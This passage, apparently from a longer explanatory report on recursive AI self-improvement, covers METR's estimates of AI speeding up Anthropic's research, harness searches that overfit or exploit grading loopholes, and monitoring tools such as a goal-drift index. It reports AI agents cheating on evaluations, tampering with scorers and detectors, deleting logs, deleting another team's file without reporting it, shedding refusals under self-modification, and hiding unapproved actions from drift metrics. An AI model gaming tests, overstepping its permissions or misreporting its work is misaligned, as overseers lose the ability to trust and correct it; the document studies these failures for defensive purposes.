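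METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a central estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

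METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other factors alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI would account for the rest. The evidence for this share is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence, Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another, and other factors probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. AI systems had also not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task independently.

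Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It warned that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

Redaction can also change the impression a report gives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would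 have told readers more.

### AI or more computing power?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the extra progress will come from that. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

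software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Under this formula, doubling the pace through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power for experiments also doubles, twice the labour is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the increase. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli's objection is about the compute researchers use to try out ideas, not the compute used for training. The dispute matters for runaway improvement because a company can copy an AI researcher almost at once but has to wait for new chips.

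### Longer tasks and better algorithms

A second METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measured what models can do by their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The study found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. The older trend was a doubling every seven months, or just over threefold a year.

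Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR also tried some that call for judgement, and the models did worse on those. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even models with long time horizons could therefore still need people to decide which experiments are worth running.

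Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offers an explanation for the rapid progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If ideas matter this much, agents that help researchers find and test them could have a large effect. But Kaplan also considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits Tadepalli's argument.

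Some of the progress comes late in training. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the changes in OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before it learns, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, lists some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5.

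The stages after pretraining must therefore have made a large difference. That is encouraging for the first route, because reinforcement learning for agents uses records of models working inside harnesses, and better harnesses could produce better records. But better training methods or harder practice tasks would explain the figures equally well.

### How much credit does the harness deserve?

None of the company-level estimates separates the harness's effect from the model's. In Anthropic's chart, code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. Claude can't run code without a harness, so the 2025 rise depended on one. But the models were also improving over this period, and a better harness might have made little difference with the models of 2023.

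Epoch AI's study of whether AI capabilities have accelerated provides a similar hint. It found faster progress on three measures, mostly covering programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, where models have no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests the difference is because recent reinforcement learning has focused on other kinds of work, and cautions that it had little early data for WeirdML V2.

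The AIDE² run isolated the effect of the harness better than any of these, because the research agent's model stayed frozen. Its gains show that a model-written harness can improve AI research on small problems, but not that the improvement would speed up the training of a leading model, where experiments are larger and a bad choice of direction can waste weeks.

A company like Anthropic may see only a modest immediate benefit from a self-written harness, because the best model-written harness in Singularity-Bench roughly equalled Claude Code. The larger benefit would come from refitting the harness to each new model without waiting for engineers. Nobody has published a measurement of how much research time that would save.

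It's also unclear what the "self" is in these cases. In *SIA*, one company's model improved a different company's model. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, engineers direct and review it, and the result is a new model with different weights. The whole organisation is using its current model to build a better one. That process can speed up a lot even if no AI system can improve itself alone.

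### What comes next?

Forecasters disagree about how far the acceleration will go. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees no clear bottleneck. He quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of the year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation now looks closer, but treats what happens afterwards as a separate question. Davidson divides the loop into three links:

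1. More capable models provide more research labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power holds it back.
3. More effort produces more capable models.

Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that the first link works. It is weaker evidence for the second, since computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and only slight evidence for the third. He concludes that progress after full automation could "still go either way", which is the same uncertainty that surrounds r.

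Davidson and Tadepalli also disagree about the second link. Davidson reasons that progress sped up when labour grew faster but computing power did not, so the bottleneck can't be severe yet. If Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments grew along with labour, we can learn much less from the past year about what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how much computing power its experiments used. Even if the loop doesn't accelerate, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

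## What goes wrong when a harness is optimised against a score?

An improvement run keeps the harness with the highest score, but a harness can score highly without being better than the others, in the simplest case through luck.

Suppose a search produces 100 harnesses that all have a true success rate of 50%, and each one attempts 50 tasks. Their scores will differ by chance. The typical size of that error, called the standard error, is

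√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.07,

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. One score will therefore usually be within about 7 points of the truth. But the best of 100 such scores will, on average, be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winning harness will appear to solve about 68% of tasks. On 50 new tasks, it will solve about half.

Real harnesses differ in quality, so the top scorer is usually better than average. If the true success rates also had a typical spread of 7 points around 50%, the top harness would score about 75% but have a true rate of about 62%. Choosing it would still be sensible, but half of its apparent lead would be luck. Using more tasks helps, since 500 would cut the standard error to about 2 points.

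### Memorised answers and loopholes

Rerunning the winning harness on the same tasks is enough to expose a lucky score, but it won't expose every problem. Suppose an improver copies the answers to five failed tasks into the harness's instructions. On a set of 50 tasks, the score rises by 10 points and stays there every time the team repeats the test. Few legitimate edits raise the score that much, so a search that selects only by score will favour the copied answers.

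A harness that exploits a loophole in the grading can also score well on new tasks. For example, if the grader checks only that a report exists, a harness that always creates an empty report will pass them.

| Why the score rose | Same tasks again | New tasks, same grading | New tasks, better grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Memorised answers | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
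| Loophole in the grading | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Better harness | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |

Each round of a search makes the problem worse, because the improver bases its next proposals on results from the same tasks. Shah and Kathrotia describe searches that ended in programs containing a table of expected answers. The programs passed every visible test and failed completely on hidden ones.

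### What an unrestricted search produced

Memorisation can be much subtler than a table of answers. *RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement), by Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), measured how much of a search's gain carries over to different work. (This Xia is not the one who led the work on Live-SWE-agent.) In statistics, regularisation means limiting how closely a model can fit its data, so that it doesn't also fit the noise.

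In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the tasks and proposed the edits to the harness. The search used 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work in which another model judges each document against 20 to 100 criteria. The researchers then tested the finished harnesses on 40 Harvey LAB tasks that the search had not used and on three other benchmarks of professional work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

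| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | Unused legal tasks | Average of other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unrestricted search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| RRSI without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

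Unrestricted search raised scores by 3.4 points on the tasks used in the search but by only 0.6 on the other benchmarks, and it more than doubled the number of tokens. Full RRSI raised scores by 1.1 points on the tasks used in the search and by 3.9 on the others.

More troubling, the two harnesses scored almost equally on the unused legal tasks. Careful teams set aside some tasks from the same benchmark for testing, but doing so here would have given no warning that one harness was nearly useless elsewhere. *Self-Harness* and Evo-Bench both rely on held-out tasks of this kind.

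Xia and colleagues also ran four existing search methods from the same starting harness and read the harnesses they produced. Meta-Harness scored highest on the search tasks, at 93.0. Its harness included a 730-word working method that began by telling the agent that a strict grader would check the document item by item, then listed the qualities to cover, such as citations and recommended fixes. The method named no task, but much of it was advice on passing this particular test, and the harness gained only 0.9 points on the other benchmarks.

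Another method, Test-Time Harness Evolution, built up about 8,500 words of instructions. About 1,000 of those words applied only to documents with marked-up changes, yet the agent had to read them on every task. On the other benchmarks, the resulting harness scored 1.7 points lower than the starting harness.

### The edit budget, the critic and the pruner

RRSI lets the improver change any part of the harness, but it limits how many changes a candidate can contain and which ones the search may keep. The edit budget in round t of T is

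b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

converted to a whole number. In the legal search, it fell from three edits to one over 20 rounds. If a candidate combines eight edits and gains two points, nobody can tell which edit helped, and each extra edit is another chance to fit a quirk of the tasks. The early rounds allow a few coordinated changes, while the late rounds test one change at a time.

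The improver also receives a history of every edit the search has tested, including each edit's purpose and its effect on score and cost. This discourages it from proposing a failed idea repeatedly until one test comes out well by chance. After three rounds without a clear gain, the search reserves one of the two candidates in each round for a part of the harness it hasn't yet changed.

The critic is a separate model call that reads each candidate's code before it is tested. It rejects code that contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark, as well as code that does nothing. This keeps a candidate with a memorised answer from getting the high score that would make it attractive. The improver may mention particular tasks when it explains an edit, as long as nothing about them enters the harness.

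A candidate that gets past the critic must also score no more than a set margin below the best harness so far. Xia and colleagues set this margin by running the unchanged starting harness several times to measure how much its score varied. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it varied by three passes out of 178 attempts. The rule stops a series of small losses from adding up, as they could under Shah and Kathrotia's gate.

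Any gain larger than the noise then has to justify its cost:

growth in tokens ≤ β₀ + β₁ × gain in score.

For coding, this allows 10% more tokens plus another 25% for each extra pass. A candidate with seven extra passes may use up to 185% more tokens, and the search accepted one that used 130% more. In the first round, the search rejected a candidate that had three extra passes and used 26% more tokens, because a gain that small could have been luck.

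The pruner looks for parts of the harness that have stopped helping. If no edit to a part has produced a gain in the last four or five rounds, the pruner suggests that the improver remove what it added there. It would be likely to target a rule like the one in AIDE₈₅ that never affected a result. But Shah and Kathrotia warn that pruning can also remove code for rare emergencies, which may be worth keeping even if it does nothing in a typical round.

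The legal search tested 32 candidates and kept only four edits. One has the agent recheck the coverage and depth of its work before finishing. The other three check the finished document and flag problems, such as a figure from the source files that it omits. These checks make sense for most office work, which probably explains why they carried over.

It's less clear how much the critic contributed. In the coding search it screened 38 candidates and rejected one outright, because the improver had edited a different part of the harness from the one it declared. The improver may have avoided benchmark-specific code because of the rule against it. The experiment in the table removed the critic, the noise rule and the cost rule together, so it can't isolate the critic's effect.

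### How large were the gains?

RRSI's largest gain on the tasks used in a search was 14.1 points, when Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 64.6% to 78.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The largest gain on a benchmark not used in the search was 4.7 points, on JobBench, from the legal search with Opus 4.8. The 14.1 and 4.7 point gains come from different models and different kinds of work, so they don't show that a third of the gain carried over.

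The improvement on other benchmarks does seem real. Xia and colleagues repeated every search from the beginning, and the second legal harness averaged 43.7 on the three other benchmarks, compared with 43.6 for the first. They also ran a search on engineering design tasks, where a simulation tests whether each design works. The score rose by 4.9 points on those tasks and by 4.3 on a separate engineering benchmark, although the 95% range for the second figure runs from 1.1 to 12.1. The simulation's result doesn't depend on the judge, so pleasing the judge can't be the whole explanation.

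The abstract reports a token saving of 30% compared with unrestricted search, while the figures in the table give 36%. RRSI's harness still used 55% more tokens than the starting harness, so some of its gain may come from doing more work on each task.

Other developers have adopted the method. *BioMed Harness* (2026), which describes an agent for finding signs of disease in samples such as blood, uses the same shrinking edit budget and a critic. Its final tests stay sealed until the search has chosen a harness.

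### Edits that pile up or collide

Growing instructions waste tokens and take up room in the agent's context. Shah and Kathrotia note that when an agent condenses a long history to make room, it can lose a restriction that the user set at the start. Adding tools can also cause problems. The model may choose the wrong tool if two have overlapping descriptions, and a large collection can perform worse than a plain command line.

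Useful edits can also interfere with one another. One edit might shorten the output of failed programs to save space, while another adds a check that reads the error message at the end of that output. Each passes its own test, but when they are combined, the first edit cuts off the message that the check needs. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which changing every part of a harness at once made it perform worse on held-out terminal tasks. They propose improving the parts separately, then testing the combined version and repairing any conflicts.

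Their own experiment shows how such problems can stay hidden until something else changes. The ungated improver had raised the turn limit from 12 to 28 without shortening old file contents and command output. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, this harness solved 12 of the 40 held-out tasks, down from 17, because Argon's longer reasoning added to an already long history. The gated harness dropped only from 16 to 15. Forty tasks are too few to rank the two harnesses, but a stronger model should normally solve more.

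### Losing safe behaviour

An agent can become less safe while its score keeps rising. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one test, an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and saving lessons from its work. In another, a search improved the workflow of an agent running Qwen2.5-72B on short programming problems. The researchers gave both agents harmful coding requests before and after the changes.

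| | Before | After | After a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The weights stayed the same in both tests, and nobody had trained either agent to be harmful. The new workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers to each request and combined them into one. This method works well for programming problems, but when the request was harmful, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous.

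The cause is less clear for memory. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience, and telling the agent to treat its memories only as references helped. But the before-and-after comparison can't show whether the lessons themselves were responsible, or whether a prompt full of programming advice makes a model more likely to write code.

Memory can also lead to score gaming, or raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. It behaved well until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds produce good ratings. In 40 cases with memories written by the researchers, leading models chose the action that had earned good feedback over the one that served the user or the business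 71.8% of the time, but they never did so without the memories.

Tools caused a different problem. In each of 25 test cases, an agent first did a harmless job, for which it might write a tool, and then a similar job where security mattered. For example, it might write a program to unpack a trusted archive and later use it on an archive designed to place files where they don't belong. Across eight models, agents did the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. About half of these failures came from insecure tools, and the rest from using a sound tool without the necessary checks. Each case targeted a known weakness, so the rate in everyday work should be lower.

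The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also examines misevolution as agents expand their memory and tools, and treats it as a form of uncontrolled AI research.

A validation gate wouldn't necessarily catch any of this. If the gate checks only whether an agent still fixes bugs, an edit that halves the agent's refusals will pass. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine also keep an archive of earlier agents. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if a team tightens its safety rules during a search, older agents in the archive keep the scores they earned under the old rules and can go on producing descendants.

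### Gaming and interfering with the evaluator

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether telling an agent not to cheat prevents score gaming, using 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. It checked every run for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. All but one model cheated at least once.

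The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and some prompts made four models cheat more. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

Benchmark answers published online could badly mislead a harness search. If an improver gives the agent a better web browser, the pass rate may rise because the agent does better research or because it finds more of these answers, and the score would be the same in both cases. The search would then keep edits that make cheating easier, even if no model wrote them for that purpose.

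Some agents also interfere with the evaluator. According to Shah and Kathrotia, audits have found self-improving agents weakening tests or changing the scoring code when they could access those files, and agents in commercial harnesses can delete records of their own actions.

An early example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the system tried to reduce these false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on, although its instructions forbade this, and the false claims continued undetected.

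Agents can also interfere with systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR's August investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### How much do current models differ?

Cheating is far more common in some models than in others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that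 another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Most of the rates below come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker itself.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
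| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven of 20 places. Google's two models ranked far apart, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how it will behave. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the task agent in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment. The researchers removed the project's history, which can contain the answers, and graded the results outside the agent's workspace. These precautions matter a great deal with a model that cheats this readily.

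The rates don't transfer directly to a harness search, because they depend on the tasks and on how easy it is to cheat. Kouremetis found a much higher rate than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, but tested earlier models on puzzles that often have solutions online. Even a low rate can matter when a search makes thousands of attempts. Testing 60 harnesses on 100 tasks takes 6,000 runs, and at 0.8% about 48 of them would involve cheating. At 62.8%, nearly 3,800 would. If cheating raises the score, the harnesses with the most cheating will tend to win, just as the luckiest of 100 equally good harnesses does.

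## Can benchmarks show which way the optimisation is heading?

If cheating raises the score that guides a search, that score can't expose the cheating. One possible safeguard is a second set of measurements. People would test the system on separate benchmarks every few rounds, and stop the loop if the results moved the wrong way. This works only if four premises hold:

1. A benchmark can measure the direction in which the system is changing.
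2. The benchmark lies outside the loop, so the search isn't optimising for it.
3. People take the measurement often enough to catch a bad change in time.
4. Someone acts on the result.

The direction of optimisation could mean whether the system is getting better at AI research, whether its gains are spreading to other kinds of work, or whether its behaviour is drifting from what its makers intended. Each needs its own measure, because an agent could improve on the first two while ignoring its instructions more often.

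### OpenAI's self-improvement index

In July 2026, OpenAI published an "RSI Index" (for recursive self-improvement) alongside its GPT-5.6 models. The launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes the index as a set of internal tests based on real AI research work. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

| Score (%) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
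|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging OpenAI's research experiments | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Writing fast programs for OpenAI's chips | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.7 | 1.7 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| Training an existing model to do better on a benchmark | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

As 虎嗅网 points out, OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks, the weights or the formula. The index can't be a simple average of the four tests in the table, because Sol's average is only 47%. Luna beats GPT-5.5 on just one of the four, by less than a point, yet its index is slightly higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a fifth test in the same suite, a set of machine-learning competitions. The index can't be a simple average of all five either, because Luna would need about 105% on the competitions to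 reach its index.

The separate tests are easier to interpret. The score for speeding up training is the share of training time saved:

score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time.

Sol therefore cut the time by about 10%, compared with 72% for the best human solution, a gap that the index of 57.9% does not show.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. The score tables in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leave out the index, and the system card discusses each test separately. Astra fixed 78% of the 41 research bugs, about four more bugs than Sol. Each bug had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. But the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse on debugging than the GPT-5.6 models they replaced.

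These tests measure how well a model can take part in AI research, but not recursive gain, which requires comparing an earlier improver with a later one. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a closer measure, a "Self-Improvement Coefficient" that relates growth in capability to the agent's own efforts. Calculating it would still require a reliable way to measure capability.

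Cheating can make a reliable measurement hard to get. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, discarding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider this figure robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research.

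### Do the gains carry over?

A rise in score is more convincing if it also appears on tasks that weren't used in the search. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tests this with increasingly unfamiliar tasks. (This Xu is not the one who ran the ungated harness experiments.) It uses six games in three pairs, which mainly test planning, reasoning and exploration. A program generates new tasks from templates, and in four of the games it can also adjust the difficulty.

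The study compared three methods of improving an agent without changing its model. The first, ACE, edits a written playbook. The second, Agentic Harness Engineering, narrowly beat Codex on Terminal-Bench. The third, Hyperagents, lets the improver edit itself as well as the agent. The study ran each method on each game, for a total of 18 combinations.

| Level | What the changed agent attempts | Combinations that improved |
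|---|---|---|
| G0 | Tasks it has already worked on | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game in the pair | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that tests a different ability | 5 of 8 (Hyperagents only) |

Gains usually carried over to new tasks in the same game, but reached the paired game only half the time. Sometimes transfer worked in only one direction. With all three methods, practising on Hero, a game about working out hidden rules, made agents better at the minesweeping game, but practising on minesweeping made them worse at Hero. The ladder's top levels may also be in the wrong order. On the four games used at G4, Hyperagents improved in two of four tests at G3 and five of eight at G4, so switching to a different ability didn't clearly make transfer harder.

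Forgetting is perhaps the more worrying result. In eight of the 18 combinations, the agent did worse when it returned to tasks it had already worked on. A team that tested only on new tasks would have missed this.

Xu and colleagues report each gain as a share of the room for improvement:

gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (reference score − score before).

An agent that rises from 0.40 to 0.55 when the reference score is 1 has closed 25% of the gap. The measure becomes erratic when an agent starts near the reference. In one game, Agentic Harness Engineering fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which counted as −179% because it had started less than 0.1 below the reference. The reference score also isn't always perfect play. On new tasks in the Combat game, the reference appears from the figures to have been Hyperagents' own final score, so its 100% means only that it did best.

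Final rankings can also mislead, because they partly reflect where each agent started. On Farm, Hyperagents finished ahead of Agentic Harness Engineering at the practised difficulty and behind it on harder tasks. But Hyperagents had also started behind on the harder tasks, and it improved while Agentic Harness Engineering got slightly worse. The change in each agent's performance is therefore a better guide than its final rank to which way a system is moving.

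Although the benchmark is meant for recursive self-improvement, none of the 915 changes kept in the main experiment altered the improver. A smaller experiment on the game Combat encouraged changes to the improver. The starting harness scored 0.751, a version with a fixed improver reached 1.207, and one that could also rewrite its improver reached 1.326. Rewriting the improver therefore accounted for about a fifth of the total gain, though this was only one comparison on one game.

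### How SAHOO measures drift

Drift is harder to measure than skill, because a test needs some account of what the makers intended. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, a paper from March, get around this by measuring how far a system has moved from where it started. In their experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B answered a question and then revised its answer for up to 20 cycles, with feedback on its quality and on any rules it had broken. After each cycle, SAHOO computed a Goal Drift Index (GDI) from four signals:

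- Semantic drift, or change in meaning. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The signal is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between the original and current answers. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.
- Lexical drift, or change in vocabulary. A statistic called the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each word or word fragment appears.
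- Structural drift, or change in layout. This is the average proportional change in features such as length, number of lines and use of lists, with each capped at 100%.
- Distributional drift, or change across many answers. The Wasserstein distance measures how far a whole collection of recent embeddings has to move to match the original collection.

The index is a weighted sum:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional.

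People labelled answers from a small calibration run as drifted or not, and the researchers chose the weights that best separated the two groups. They used the same labels to set a threshold of 0.44, above which the loop stops. SAHOO always compares an answer with the original, so it can detect drift that builds up through many small changes.

A second safeguard is the constraint preservation score, the share of explicit rules (such as writing valid Python and not inventing facts) that an answer obeys. The loop stops if this score reaches zero, which is a weak condition because an answer that breaks one critical rule out of five still scores 0.8. In that case, the loop then prompts the model to fix the problem.

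SAHOO also estimates the risk of regression, meaning the chance that the next answer will fall more than a margin δ below the best so far:

risk ≈ Φ((Q_best − δ − Q_next) ÷ σ).

Q_best is the best quality score so far, Q_next is the score predicted by a straight line through past results, and σ is how much past scores have varied. Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the result into a probability. If the best score is 0.80, the margin 0.05, the prediction 0.78 and σ 0.04, the risk is Φ(−0.75), or about 23%. A clear downward trend raises the estimated risk. The risk threshold in the experiment was about 0.80, so the loop continued unless a setback was very likely.

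Some setbacks are likely in a long series of cycles. If each cycle independently has a 60% chance of improving the answer, the chance that ten in a row improve it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Finally, the Capability Alignment Ratio compares what the system gained with how far it moved:

ratio = (current quality − original quality) ÷ GDI.

### What SAHOO found

The main experiment used 63 tasks of each type.

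| | Code | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, first → last | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.689 → 0.805 |
| Goal Drift Index | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
| Constraint preservation | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Capability Alignment Ratio, as reported | 0.671 | 0.599 | 0.675 |
| The same ratio, from the averages above | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Performance on code and mathematics tasks improved by 17% to 18% with no rule violations. Performance on truthfulness tasks improved by less than 4%, and all 170 violations occurred there, more than half of them invented facts. Sahoo and colleagues plausibly suggest that polishing an answer can make it more fluent but less accurate. This loss of accuracy would be easy to miss, since drift was almost the same for all three types of task.

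The reported ratios understate this difference. Under the paper's formula, the averages imply that truthfulness gained about a fifth as much per unit of drift as the other two. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.07 and 0.60. The paper also gives two figures for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles, 27.5% and 91.5%.

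The larger problem is that the experiment had no unmonitored group, so the results can't show that the safeguards reduced drift. Sahoo and colleagues only expect that a loop without them would drift much more. The system was also revising answers, and the paper describes no lasting change to a harness or the model's weights. A team could apply the index to a harness by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and comparing their outputs.

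The paper also asks whether drift would run away. In its simplified model, each cycle multiplies existing drift by L and adds L times the average gain in quality, μ. If L is below 1, drift settles at

Lμ ÷ (1 − L).

With L = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, drift settles at 0.1. If L is 1 or more and quality keeps rising, drift grows every cycle. The model is reliable only if L stays constant, and a harness that rewrites itself could easily change L.

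### Two changes with the same drift score

Suppose an agent prepares refunds for an online shop and waits for a person to approve each one. One edit to its harness has it present each refund as a short table. Another has it send the money without waiting, and report that the refund has gone out. With invented but reasonable values for the four signals, the two edits get the same score:

| Signal | Weight | New layout | No approval |
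|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Lexical | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Structural | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Distributional | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Goal Drift Index | | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Both scores are half the threshold, so the loop would continue in either case. The index measures only distance, which doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Even an improvement requires some distance, because correcting a wrong answer changes its meaning. The index could be even more misleading if the agent sent the money but still reported that the refund was awaiting approval, because the text would be identical and the index would be zero.

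A rule against sending unapproved refunds immediately distinguishes the two edits, provided someone thought to write it and the test checks the agent's actions as well as its report. The refusal tests by Shao and colleagues work similarly, because refusing fewer harmful requests is clearly worse. The Goal Drift Index is more useful for flagging changes that nobody anticipated, so that people can inspect them.

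So people can measure the direction of change where they can say in advance what a bad change looks like. The other premises are about whether those measurements stay trustworthy and whether they have any effect.

### Keeping the tests outside the loop

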